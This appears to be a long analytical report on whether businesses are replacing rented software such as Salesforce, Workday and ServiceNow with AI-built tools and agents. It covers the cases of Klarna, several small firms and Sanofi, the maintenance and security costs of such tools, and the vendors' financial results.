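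It's hard to say how much of the reduction was due to AI. Fintech Takes noticed in the filing that customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in 2023 and by only $37 million in 2024, the year the AI assistant launched. Lower software bills were also part of Klarna's pitch to investors, so Siemiatkowski had a reason to talk them up.

Klarna has managed without the two products. It reported that revenue grew 25% in 2025 to $3.5 billion, though it still lost $0.79 per share. Between late 2022 and late 2025, its revenue rose by 104% while operating expenses fell by 8%. In the second quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating income was $91 million, about three times that of a year earlier. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 12% and the net loss shrank, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Klarna would probably have had a worse two years if it had lost track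 of its merchants or failed to pay its staff. But it credits "AI-enabled productivity" for its lower costs without separating out software, and its results would look much the same if dropping Salesforce had saved nothing.

### Custom applications, with several vendors still involved

Klarna's experience best fits the reading of "shift to AI" as companies building their own applications. Klarna built the knowledge graph, Kiki and some customer workflows itself, and AI helped build them or makes them useful. The fit is partial because payroll went to Deel, and some other work went to Slack and to vendors Klarna won't name. That spending moved from one subscription to another, so a strict count of money shifting to AI would exclude it.

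Klarna's case gives less support to the idea that companies will replace their old software with agents from a new supplier. Klarna worked closely with OpenAI, but the assistant they made together took over contractors' tasks, and Klarna replaced Salesforce and Workday with other things. Agents were also not the reason Klarna stayed with old vendors. It kept Slack, and Siemiatkowski praised Slack's ordinary workflow feature.

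Klarna is also an unusual customer. It has its own software developers, and Siemiatkowski flew to San Francisco to offer Klarna to OpenAI as a "guinea pig". He valued building tools in-house partly because employees learned from it. One team built a chatbot that interviewed staff about their jobs, though he admitted that Klarna might now buy such a tool because start-ups had begun selling them. A manufacturer with a small IT department would benefit less from building its own tools.

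In February 2026 Siemiatkowski predicted a change that went far beyond what Klarna had done. In the 20VC interview, published two days before Mensch spoke to CNBC, he argued that agents would soon make it so easy to move data between vendors that customers would no longer be tied to their systems of record. According to the summary in TeamDay's *Klarna CEO* (2026), he had built a prototype himself by giving a Claude agent an open-source accounting system and CRM program and asking it to book invoices. He said it worked "really, really well". But he expected a plumbing firm to buy such a system off the shelf rather than "vibe code" it (have AI write it from a description), and he had come to believe that adoption would take longer than people think.

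## Small firms that replaced Salesforce

Some fairly small firms have begun to build their own software, though Siemiatkowski expected a plumbing firm to keep buying its software off the shelf. In July 2026, The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* reported that at least five companies with 20 to 70 employees had ended contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot, another seller of CRM software, within six months. They replaced those products with applications they had built using AI.

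李, in *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, retells the findings for Chinese investors and gives details of four firms. Three of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Greenleaf also used Replit, and Atonom used Lovable, a similar service that turns a written description into a web application. The build times for these two firms come from marketing material: Replit's customer story, *Greenleaf Replaces Salesforce with Custom CRM Built in 25 Hours*, and a page by Lovable.

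| Firm | Staff | Dropped | Built with | Time taken | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management, property investor | About 55 | Salesforce, Entrata, Yardi | Replit, Claude Code | 25 hours for the CRM | Not given; reported saving about $100,000 a year | About $3,600 a year |
| Seattle Seawolves, rugby team | 70 | Salesforce, AXS ticketing | Claude Code | Four engineers, four months | Not given; reported saving about $100,000 | Not given |
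| Hank AI, medical software | 24 | Salesforce | Claude Code | Not given | $40,000 a year | About $500 a year, expected |
| Atonom, AI agents | 45 | Salesforce | Lovable | Three hours for a first prototype | $40,000 a year | About $1,200 a year |

According to 李, Bobby Mukherjee, chief executive of the IT consultancy Loka, gave a range of 40% to 80% for the savings of a few of his own clients. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* gives that range as the five firms' savings on software costs, which seems to be a misreading. Atonom and Hank AI report much larger savings on the product they replaced, of 97% and 99%.

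Very little of this money goes to AI companies. Even if Lovable received all of Atonom's $1,200, that would be only 3% of the old contract, and Atonom would have kept the rest. The firms also dropped systems of record, which Mensch had expected companies to keep.

### Paying for a tenth of the product

Greenleaf buys distressed buildings in the American South, repairs them and rents them out. Dave Codrea, a partner in the firm, told Replit that he uses about 10% of most software he buys. He wanted Salesforce to list the people Greenleaf had spoken to and the people on its mailing list. His business also changes every two years or so, and somebody who rents a restaurant from him is unlikely to rent an apartment next. Old customer records are therefore worth less to him than they were to Klarna, so he had less to lose by leaving Salesforce.

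Replit's story suggests that Greenleaf had given up on Salesforce before it built anything. The firm went back to Google spreadsheets, which annoyed its staff. Codrea then watched another business owner build an application at a networking event and decided to try it himself, though he had never developed software. His CRM cost $150 to $200 to build. Atonom had also considered going back to spreadsheets, so for both firms AI was an alternative to spreadsheets as much as to Salesforce.

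It is hard to tell how much of Greenleaf's $100,000 saving came from software. 李 reports that the firm had employed one full-time person and an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account. If the saving includes a $70,000 salary, the software vendors lost at most $30,000.

Atonom might have made most of its saving by switching to a cheaper Salesforce plan. Its chief revenue officer, Gabe Larsen, said the $40,000 covered 25 or 30 people, which is at least $1,300 each. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* reports that the plan was meant for much larger teams. Salesforce's *Thinking of Vibe Coding Your CRM* advertises a basic package for small businesses at the price of a streaming subscription. If that means $20 per user a month, 30 people would cost $7,200 a year. Assuming the basic package met its needs, Atonom could have saved $32,800 by changing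 plans, and building its own CRM saved only another $6,000.

The old price is uncertain. novlinigtm points out in *Why “Vibecoding Your Own CRM” Almost Never Works* that Larsen had put the contract at about $30,000 in a public post.

Atonom sells AI agents that do sales work, and its own CRM now passes each new lead to one of them, which phones the person and follows up by email. A cheaper plan might not have made this so easy. Larsen also thought it odd to tell customers to use agents while running his own sales team on Salesforce, a reason to switch that a firm selling office furniture would not have.

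### Sixteen engineer-months

The Seawolves' project was much larger than Codrea's. The team's owner, Adrian Balfour, said four engineers spent four months building the replacement for Salesforce and the ticketing system. At an assumed $12,000 a month per engineer for pay and overheads, those 16 engineer-months cost $192,000.

The club reports saving about $100,000 on software. EMARKETER gives this as an annual figure, while 李 and PYMNTS give no period. If the saving is annual, the club will recover the cost of building the replacement in about 1.9 years, not counting maintenance. If it was a one-time saving, the club is still about $92,000 short of recovering that cost.

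Maintenance lengthens the payback time. If *B* is the cost of building, *S* the yearly saving and *M* the yearly cost of upkeep, the project pays for itself after *B* / (*S* − *M*) years. If one engineer spends a quarter of the year on upkeep, at a cost of $36,000, the payback time is three years. If upkeep takes half the engineer's year, the payback time is almost seven years, and by then the club may well want a different system. However, the engineers may have worked on the project only part-time. If building cost half as much and upkeep took a quarter of an engineer's year, the club would recover its money in 18 months.

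*What you can't vibe code* (Brikman, 2026) puts maintenance at 60% to 90% of software's total cost. For a system that cost $192,000 to build, this implies between $288,000 and $1.7 million of later work. For Codrea's $200 application, it implies at most $1,800 over its whole life, but he already pays about $3,600 a year. The rule dates from when the first version was expensive to write. Now that AI has made that cheap, a firm would do better to estimate the hours of upkeep directly.

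Balfour also said that revenue since the season began in March was up about 25% from a year earlier. That could matter more than the saving on software. If the club normally takes in $4 million a year, the increase is worth $1 million, and the new ticketing system would need to account for only a tenth of it to match the $100,000 saving. But a rugby team's revenue also depends on its results and opponents, and Balfour's figure doesn't separate their effects from that of the ticketing system.

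Few firms of 70 people could repeat the project. In a profile, the Seattle Seawolves describe Balfour as the founder and chairman of Envorso, a consulting firm that helps companies such as Ford and BMW use AI. The club announced its ticketing platform as a partnership with Envorso Sports, which worked on it from planning to launch. 李 counts the four engineers among the club's own staff, but the club also had access to a technology consultancy, which most small firms would have to hire.

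Envorso could also offer the platform to other teams, which would make it a software vendor like AXS. If five clubs split the $192,000 equally, each would pay $38,400, and the Seawolves' payback time, excluding maintenance costs, would fall to less than five months.

### What $500 a year leaves out

Hank AI let its $40,000 Salesforce contract lapse in January 2026 and expects to spend about $500 a year on its own application. That might cover hosting and some use of an AI model, but not much of anyone's time.

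Suppose an employee spends three hours a week fixing errors, adding fields and helping colleagues. At $75 an hour, this costs $11,700 a year. An outside firm might charge $8,000 for a yearly security test, and backups and monitoring might cost another $1,000. With the original $500, the application would cost $21,200 a year. Hank AI would still save $18,800 a year, less than half of the $39,500 calculated from the headline figures.

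If the one person who knows the code leaves and a successor needs six weeks to learn the system, those 240 hours cost $18,000, nearly the whole year's saving. AI has reduced this risk, because a coding agent can read the program and explain how it works. But the agent can't determine from the code why one hospital gets a discount if nobody wrote down the reason.

Rented software takes up staff time too, as Greenleaf's full-time administrator shows. Atonom got rid of a dedicated CRM administrator, and its head of finance now looks after the custom application in his spare time. Semjonova (2026) relays an estimate in *Salesforce SMB Customers Switch to Vibe-Coded CRMs* that enterprise software can cost up to four times its advertised price. For Hank AI that would mean up to $160,000 a year, which seems high for a firm of 24 people. But if its staff used to spend three hours a week on Salesforce,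 the $11,700 for upkeep is not an extra cost.

The work is also hard to schedule. A custom CRM may take invoices from the accounting program and replies from the email system, and either vendor can change its connection without asking Hank AI. SaaStr, which runs events for the software industry, warns that such a link can stop working silently and leave the sales forecast wrong. SaaStr has three people and more than 20 agents. One of its in-house agents has over 14,000 lines of code in 74 files, and SaaStr's founder says it works because somebody looks after it constantly.

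Brikman relays the story of a start-up that replaced its task-tracking products with its own tool, then went back. An employee who led software testing built the tool, and in March 2026 a relative of another employee wrote that everyone had switched and that it was far better. In late July she reported that the firm had returned to Linear, one of the rented products, because maintaining its own tool took too much time away from people's work. This is a second-hand story about one company, but it shows that three hours of maintenance a week may be cheap at $75 an hour and still be too much if they belong to the only person who can test the product.

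Hank AI and Atonom had been without Salesforce for about six months when The Information wrote about them, which was longer than the start-up had lasted without it.

### Security flaws

A CRM system contains customers' names, phone numbers and contract terms, and salespeople need to reach it over the internet. The program therefore has to check whether each user is allowed to see the record they request. If it checks only that the user has logged in, a salesperson who changes the number in a web address from 41 to 42 may see a colleague's customer. Security specialists call this flaw broken access control. The application looks normal in a demonstration, so an owner who cannot read code is unlikely to notice the flaw.

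*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) lists this among the most common problems, along with faulty login checks and injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form and the program runs it. The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications they studied and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity.

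The 91% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a large program has many places where a mistake can occur. If a program has 20 such places and each has an 11% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. Handwritten software has vulnerabilities too, and the 91% is reported without a comparable figure for it. The severity ratings are more worrying for a small firm, since a single missing access check can expose its whole customer list.

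The same researchers found that two ways of using the tools helped most: telling the agent to write software ready for real use, and running the agent in a harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) with added security checks. A finance manager building a CRM in three hours may not know to do either.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) tested whether AI models write secure code. Veracode, which sells security tools, gave the models coding tasks without mentioning security and checked the results for known kinds of flaw. Nearly all the code was valid, but on average only 56% of it passed the security tests, about the same as a year earlier. The best model in the July 2026 ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones.

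Veracode ran the models without the tools, safeguards or human review that a professional team would add, so its results probably make the Seawolves' four engineers look more careless than they were. The results better show what happens when someone like Codrea, who says he doesn't open the code and edit it, accepts a model's first answer.

Automatic checks can help such users. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a scanner in Lovable that looks for security problems and can fix them without a programmer. The paper also reports a test in which a different scanner found weaknesses in several of seven early products, which ranged from 500 to 6,000 lines. Seven products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, but their sizes suggest that even a small application needs checking.

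Some leaks come from privacy settings rather than faulty code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported in May that the security firm Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two similar services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including one that exposed a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Some of the services made new applications public unless the user changed a setting.

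Replit's chief executive replied that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. That is true, but a larger company's IT department would normally check the setting before anybody entered customer data. At Greenleaf, Codrea has been encouraging colleagues with no technical background to build their own tools, so many applications may soon need this check.

A firm can add this risk to its costs. If a leak would cost Hank AI $200,000 and has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, more than half of the $18,800 left after maintenance. Only the risk beyond that of using Salesforce counts, because Salesforce customers can suffer leaks too. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in March 2026 when he called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable". According to The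 Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, his agency warned that AI-written code can be unreliable and hard to maintain, but expected it to disrupt SaaS over several years.

### What small firms can skip

The head of finance at Atonom built a prototype, the sales team tried it, and soon nobody was logging in to Salesforce. It had 25 or 30 users, so he could ask each one what was missing. A company with 400 salespeople needs rules about who may see which region's data, a record of every change, and a system that a new employee can learn without asking the person who built it. It may also have spent years adding its own workflows for prices, products and promises to customers. Engine, a business-travel company with about 1,000 employees, has used Salesforce for nearly a decade. One of its executives estimated that leaving would take at least a year, and the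 company has no plans to leave.

Small firms can also find Salesforce hard to leave. SaaStr still keeps all its customer records there, although its AI agents do nearly all the reading and writing. Rival vendors offered to move the company off Salesforce for free. It refused because three of its most important agents work only within Salesforce, and it estimated that rebuilding everything would cost more than $200,000 and cause three to four months of poorer service.

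SaaStr now pays about 15 times as much for agents as for its CRM licences. If it bought no other software, AI would account for about 94% of its software spending without any subscription being cancelled. A firm like this matters more to Mensch's forecast than Atonom does.

Martin reports in *Why Vibe-Coded CRMs Are Not the End of Salesforce* that Fred Turner, who runs the health insurer Curative, says he cancelled a $600,000 Salesforce contract after his company built a replacement in two months. Turner agreed that maintenance was one of the hardest parts but thought the effort worthwhile for most businesses of a reasonable size. Martin also noticed that Anthropic, whose tools several of these firms used, was advertising for Salesforce developers.

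Five firms can't show how common it is for small companies to replace Salesforce. The Information's article doesn't give the number of similar companies that stayed, or that tried to build a replacement and failed. The firms are also unusual. Atonom sells AI agents, Hank AI makes software, and Balfour chairs an AI consultancy. Only Greenleaf resembles an ordinary small business. Lovable, a tool vendor, had already published Atonom's story in February, five months before The Information's article, and it has no reason to publicise customers who went back to Salesforce.

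To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to follow a random sample of small customers for a year or two and separate those that built a replacement from those that moved to a cheaper vendor. Even then, the number of firms would be a poor measure of the money involved. The four firms' reported savings total about $278,000 a year if the Seawolves' figure is annual, which is less than half the value of the one contract that Turner says he cancelled.

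## Sanofi and ServiceNow

Sanofi, the French drugmaker, is trying something similar to what the small firms did, but with about 75,000 employees. It is reportedly cutting its use of ServiceNow, rented software that large companies use to handle requests to IT, personnel and other departments. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, wants AI agents to take over 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors now do. He aims to save at least $10 million a year, about 36 times what the four small firms reported saving combined.

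PYMNTS describes the plan as an 80% cut in Sanofi's use of ServiceNow, which would be much worse for ServiceNow. PYMNTS and 李 both retell the same article in The Information, and 李's version is more detailed. If it is right, much of the 80% may be work that contractors do.

ServiceNow is mainly a workflow application, so this case is closer to Mensch's forecast than the Klarna case, which involved systems of record. But Frenehard is more cautious than Mensch about how easy software is to make. In Computer Weekly's *Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer, Sanofi*, he calls custom software "hard to write" and says Sanofi is instead building custom workflows, which are much easier.

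### A broken label printer

Suppose a label printer breaks down in one of Sanofi's packaging halls. Under the old arrangement, the operator opens ServiceNow, chooses a category and describes the fault. ServiceNow creates a ticket, a numbered record that stays open until somebody solves the problem, and puts it in a queue. A contractor's employee reads the ticket, looks up the printer in the equipment register, asks the operator if they have tried restarting it, and forwards the ticket to a technician on site. ServiceNow records each step and warns the team if it is about to miss the agreed deadline.

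The new arrangement uses four products. Sanofi's developers write the agents with Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, so these two are used mostly before the printer breaks. Snowflake, an online service for storing and analysing company data, holds the facts the agent needs, such as the printer's model and location. Elementum, a Utah start-up, supplies the software that moves the report through its steps.

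The operator now only types that the labels are smeared, and the agent identifies the printer and judges how urgent the fault is. Elementum's *Open orchestration for enterprise IT* explains that AI interprets a request, fixed rules enforce deadlines and approvals, and people make the decisions that are risky or hard to undo. If the agent is not confident enough about a request, it passes the request to the rules or to a person. Here the agent might suggest cleaning the print head, then order a new one if the rules allow parts at that price, and call the technician only to fit it. Elementum logs every action. The technician's work stays the same, but the contractor no longer has to read, look up and forward the ticket.

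Sanofi rents Elementum to run the work and Snowflake to store the data. A company that rents Elementum is still renting software, although Snowflake (2026) calls Elementum "the AI-native replacement for legacy SaaS". Commercially, Elementum differs from legacy SaaS mainly in charging by use rather than per user. Its promise of "no lock-in, ever" seems optimistic, because if Sanofi builds 300 workflows in Elementum, it will have to rebuild them all to leave.

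Sanofi could have bought agents from ServiceNow. Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow was selling agents that do IT, personnel and finance work and leave a full audit trail. One customer, the electronic-signature company Docusign, wanted them to resolve 90% of its IT tickets without human help. Anthropic may be paid in either case, because ServiceNow has made Claude the default model in its tool for building agents, according to Anthropic's *ServiceNow chooses Claude to power customer apps and increase internal productivity* (2026).

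Cost and control of its data therefore probably mattered more to Sanofi than any lack of agents at ServiceNow. In Snowflake's announcement, Frenehard complains that Sanofi spent years moving data in and out of expensive software "just to access our own data".

### Where the $10 million would come from

The $10 million target works out at $133 per employee a year. Elementum puts the five-year cost of a product like ServiceNow, including installation, at $15 million to $25 million, or $3 million to $5 million a year. Elementum has a reason to exaggerate this cost, though a company as large as Sanofi may pay more than most. If Sanofi's cost is in that range, cancelling ServiceNow completely would save at most half of the $10 million. The rest would have to come from other software and contractors.

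For example, Sanofi might spend $5 million a year on the software and $10 million on contractors. If it cut both by 80%, it would save $4 million on software and $8 million on contractors, or $12 million in total. It could then spend $2 million on the new arrangement and still meet its target. Ten developers at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million, leaving $500,000 for Elementum, Snowflake and the AI models. That is tight for a company of this size, so the old costs were probably higher than in this example.

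In July, Semjonova quoted a claim that Sanofi had already "saved millions of dollars this year" by using ServiceNow less. Later that month, the consulting firm Deloitte promoted a webinar with Elementum on Sanofi's connected agents. By November, according to LeMagIT's *Sanofi nettoie son SIRH pour y lâcher ses agents IA*, Sanofi was deploying agents for personnel work, from recruitment to coaching. It had cleaned up its personnel system first, so in this case the agents add to an existing system of record. It remains unclear how much of the 80% has moved.

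Employees seem willing to use agents. Frenehard told Computer Weekly that 65,000 of them use Concierge, Sanofi's in-house assistant, every month. He wants it to save them from switching between programs, and said that staff "no longer interact with a system of record". Those programs still hold the records, but fewer employees may need seats in them.

### Why a large company takes longer

Frenehard describes Sanofi as the product of 53 years of acquisitions "that were never integrated successfully". It has about 2,500 systems, and each exchanges data with others. If only a tenth of them are linked to ServiceNow, and each link takes two days to rebuild and test, the work would take 500 working days. AI can write the new links quickly, but somebody who knows the old system still has to check that the right data arrive.

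The equipment register is often wrong too. Elementum's *Agentic AI for ITSM* acknowledges that poor data in such registers has frustrated automation projects for a decade. If the label printer moved from Lyon to Frankfurt last year but the register still lists it in Lyon, an agent may send the wrong technician. A contractor who has worked with the site for years might know about the move.

Permissions are also harder to manage because Sanofi operates in 70 countries. When an employee changes jobs or moves abroad, the new workflows have to grant the access she now needs and revoke the rest. An agent that can order parts needs its own spending limit.

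In a drug factory, a technician can simply replace a broken office printer, but if the printer puts expiry dates on vaccine boxes, the quality department may have to approve the repair and check the first labels before production restarts. An inspector may ask about that repair years later, so the program that records it becomes part of the evidence. Sanofi has to test and document such a program before relying on it, and must keep its old tickets readable after it stops using ServiceNow. Frenehard told Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) that Sanofi has an AI oversight board and keeps people involved in decisions.

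The contract also affects when a company should expect savings from switching. A company that has agreed to pay for a fixed number of seats until 2028 saves nothing on them by moving its work in 2026, while also paying for the new tools. Elementum has designed its sales pitch around this problem. It offers to have a first workflow running on top of ServiceNow within 30 to 60 days, then take over more work before each renewal so that the customer can sign a smaller contract. 李 reports that some large companies are now asking their software vendors for shorter contracts or better terms while they raise their AI budgets. Shorter contracts would make it cheaper to leave later, even for companies not yet planning to.

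Frenehard acknowledged considerable resistance to his plan within his own team. This is unsurprising, because some employees in a large IT department have spent years becoming experts in the product he wants to use less. They may be protecting their jobs, but they are also likely to know why a strange-looking approval rule exists, and Sanofi needs their help to rebuild it.

Bobby Mukherjee, whose consultancy Loka has helped a few clients replace software, usually advises companies to keep the software they rent and build on top of it. He thinks replacing it is slow and takes engineers away from work that sets the business apart. Genpact's *How a pharmaceutical company transformed IT support with agentic AI* describes an unnamed drug company that added agents to its IT support and kept ServiceNow underneath. Genpact sells this service, so it is unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks, but the drug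 company avoided most of the migration work that Sanofi has taken on.

### Workday customers that use other companies' agents

Companies can also keep their system of record and buy agents elsewhere. According to The Information's October 2026 article *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday*, AI is unlikely to completely replace Workday, the personnel system that Klarna dropped. But some Workday customers already use agents from other suppliers, which could limit Workday's growth.

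An employee might ask such an agent for four weeks of parental leave. The agent checks her leave balance in Workday and the company's policy, asks her manager to approve the dates, and enters them in Workday. Payroll then uses the dates as before. Workday is still the system of record, as Mensch expected, but another company sold the agent that did the work.

That matters because Workday wants to sell agents itself. It gives away some of its AI for now to encourage customers to use it, and plans to charge for more of it from next year, according to LeMagIT's *Workday : de l'IA gratuite, en attendant qu'elle paie* (2026). Suppose a customer pays Workday $1 million a year, and Workday expects this to rise by 10% a year as the customer adds agents, reaching $1.33 million after three years. If the customer buys its agents elsewhere, it may keep renewing at $1 million. Workday would then earn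 $330,000 a year less than planned, even though the customer has cancelled nothing. Workday could recover part of this by charging outside agents for access to its data.

Workday argues that customers need more than the data it holds. *The Reinvention of Workday* (Bersin, 2026) reports its warning that companies that copy their data out and build agents around the copy would end up with a "shadow ERP", an unofficial duplicate of their central business system. The duplicate would cost millions and lack Workday's compliance rules. In the leave example, an agent without those rules might approve dates that break the employee's contract or local law. The warning is reasonable, but it applies less to agents that work through Workday and leave its rules in force. Bersin, who analyses the personnel-software industry, had just met a personnel chief in Europe who was rebuilding such a system anyway.

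In his podcast *Workday Earnings Call*, Bersin asks where a company that threw out Workday would put all its information. He mentions the data company Databricks as a possibility but doesn't expect such a move soon. Sanofi is going some way in that direction with Snowflake, a rival of Databricks. "All our data shall be on Snowflake," Frenehard said in SiliconANGLE's *Sanofi aims to cut AI-driven drug development timelines in half with Snowflake* (2026), and called Snowflake an operating system on which workflows run. But having all the data in Snowflake doesn't make Snowflake the system of record.

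In *Workday and A16z*, Otter expects leaving Workday to become easier, but still not easy. He points out that Workday began as a reinvention of an older product, PeopleSoft, and thinks it could reinvent itself again.

Workday has begun to accept that employees may not open its program. On 13 October it announced that people could find information, take action and approve work through its agents inside Claude, under their company's existing permissions and approval rules. Whiting (2026) reported in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* that Workday also agreed to buy C1.ai, which controls what people and agents may access. If this works, customers will still depend on Workday to decide what an agent may do, even when the agent comes from another company.

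### ServiceNow's 97% renewal rate

ServiceNow (2026) makes a similar case in a paper from March 2026. It concedes that AI will replace "some feature-specific software" but argues that AI depends on workflows with rich business context. In response to the July reports about Sanofi and others, the company said that most of its customers were expanding their use of ServiceNow, and it cited a renewal rate of 97% for the first quarter of 2026. The rate was also 97% in the third quarter of 2025, or 98% without one large federal agency that closed, according to Webull's *ServiceNow (NOW) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

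A high renewal rate is good evidence that few customers are leaving, but it covers only contracts that were due for renewal. If contracts typically last three years, about two-thirds of customers did not have to decide whether to renew in a given year, and many of those who did had signed before AI could write much of their software.

The rate may also count customers who stay but buy less as full renewals. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers that each pay $1 million, all up for renewal. Three leave, 20 cut their spending by 80%, and the other 77 spend 25% more. If the vendor deducts only the customers it lost, its renewal rate is 97%, and it can truthfully say that most customers are spending more. Yet its revenue has grown only from $100 million to $100.25 million.

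ServiceNow is in a much better position than this imaginary vendor. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reported that ServiceNow's revenue rose 20.5% to $4.106 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company had raised its AI target to $1.7 billion. Its contracted revenue due to be recognised within 12 months also rose 20.5%, to $13.65 billion, but the company expects this growth to slow. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* gives its growth forecast for the fourth quarter as 18.5%. A year earlier, its fourth-quarter forecast was 23%. Outside agents may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger.

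Sanofi's plan is far too small to explain it. Even if ServiceNow lost the whole $10 million, that would be 0.06% of its current annual revenue. About 16 customers would have to make cuts of that size to lower ServiceNow's growth by one percentage point. If all 16 renewed with smaller contracts, the renewal rate might not change.

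## Salesforce's results and its response

Klarna and the small firms that dropped Salesforce had paid it too little for their loss to be visible in its accounts. Salesforce expects revenue of about $46 billion in the financial year that ends in January 2027. Fred Turner says he cancelled a $600,000 contract, but nearly 700 customers of that size would have to leave in one year to lower Salesforce's growth by a percentage point. Mensch, however, was talking about more than half of the software companies buy. If a shift that large had begun to take customers from Salesforce, the leading seller of CRM software, some sign of it should appear in the company's results.

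### How lost business would appear

Suppose a manufacturer rents Salesforce for 1,000 salespeople at $150 a month each, or $1.8 million a year, under a three-year contract that runs until the end of January 2028. Agents now do so much of the work that 800 seats would be enough. The manufacturer still has to pay for 1,000 until the contract ends, so Salesforce's revenue won't fall until February 2028, when it drops by $360,000 a year. Salesforce could keep all 1,000 seats by cutting the price to $120, but it would lose the same amount.

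An earlier sign would be a change in the remaining performance obligation, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the vendor has not yet recognised. On 31 October 2026 the manufacturer's contract has 15 months left, so it adds $2.25 million to Salesforce's total. Salesforce also reports the part due within 12 months, which here is $1.8 million. If the manufacturer is unsure how many seats it will need and renews for one year instead of three, the 12-month part stays the same, but the contract adds no revenue beyond the 12 months. Customers' doubts should therefore show first in the revenue contracted for more than a year ahead.

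The number of seats and the renewal rate would also help, but Salesforce's release for the quarter to July 2026 gives neither.

### The quarter to October 2026

Salesforce's revenue for the three months to 31 October was $11.63 billion, 13% more than a year earlier (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought, contributed $470 million of this, according to 东方财富网's summary of Salesforce's filing, *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). That part of the growth is not evidence that customers are buying more of Salesforce's older products.

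Informatica probably contributed nothing to the year-earlier quarter. Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) reported on 3 December 2025, a month after that quarter ended, that the purchase had just closed. In August, Salesforce (2026) also forecast that Informatica would add slightly more than four percentage points to growth, which is about what the whole $470 million comes to. Revenue in the year-earlier quarter was $10.26 billion, so growth without Informatica was

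(11.63 − 0.47) / 10.26 − 1 = 8.8%.

Two smaller purchases, Fin and Contentful, probably added a little more. Salesforce expected them to bring in $200 million by the end of January. If a third of that came in by October, growth excluding all three purchases was about 8%.

Salesforce (2025) reported growth of 9% for the same quarter of 2025, so the older business is growing almost as fast as it was a year ago. Its growth seems to have picked up since the summer, because the same subtraction gives only 6% to 7% for the quarter to July 2026. Customers are not leaving in large numbers, although higher prices could be making up for some lost seats.

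Salesforce forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which would be growth of 8% to 10%. Growth appears to slow from 13% mostly because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier, when it expected roughly $300 million in revenue from it. Without Informatica in either year, and without about $130 million from Fin and Contentful in the later one, growth would be 6% to 7%. That would still be a slowdown of one or two points, but Salesforce may beat its forecast. Its revenue for the quarter to October was $130 million above the top of its forecast range, which added 1.3 points to growth.

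Contracted revenue looks less healthy. It totaled $65.3 billion, up 10%, including $33.6 billion due within 12 months, up 14%. The remaining $31.7 billion, due later, was only about 5% more than a year before, even though the total now includes Informatica's contracts. This later part also shrank by $1.1 billion between July and October. Software companies often sign many of their contracts at the end of their financial year, so an autumn dip may be normal, but the total hardly moved in the same months a year earlier.

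Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had "extended contract duration across all segments", according to Wheatley. Longer contracts should have increased the later part. He may have meant only newly signed contracts, which would take time to change the total. If he meant all contracts, the figures fit better with 李's report that some large companies are asking vendors for shorter contracts.

Salesforce's results show little sign of price cuts. Its operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, though lower costs may have masked any cuts. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) also reports a 29% fall in cash flow from operations, but one quarter's cash flow depends heavily on when customers pay. Earnings per share are a poor guide here because Salesforce had bought back about 14% of its shares, so they rose 13% even though net income fell 2.5%.

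### Agentforce's recurring revenue

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building and running agents. If a shopper asks where her parcel is, an agent can look up the order in Salesforce, reply and record the exchange. Without the agent, an employee with a seat would do this.

Salesforce measured Agentforce sales by annual recurring revenue. This was $540 million for October 2025, according to Alpha Spread, and more than $1.5 billion for July 2026, according to Salesforce's August release. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives the April figure and reports that the December results did not include one.

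| End of quarter | Agentforce recurring revenue | Growth over a year | Change in what Salesforce reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $540 million | 330% | None |
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | 205% | None |
| July 2026 | More than $1.5 billion | More than 240% | Wider definition, including Slackbot and Headless 360 |
| October 2026 | Not published | Not published | Number of tasks instead |

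Despite the impressive percentages, the quarterly increases in dollars had stopped growing. Recurring revenue rose by about $330 million a quarter from October to April, then by a little over $300 million from April to July, even though Salesforce had begun to count more products, including Slackbot, its assistant in Slack. Under the old definition, the last increase was probably even smaller.

The new measure, the number of tasks Salesforce's AI completes, is harder to use, partly because it doesn't show what customers pay. Salesforce reported 7.2 billion tasks for the quarter to October, compared with 4 billion for the quarter before. In August it had put that earlier number at 3.2 billion, and EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) describes the 4 billion as restated.

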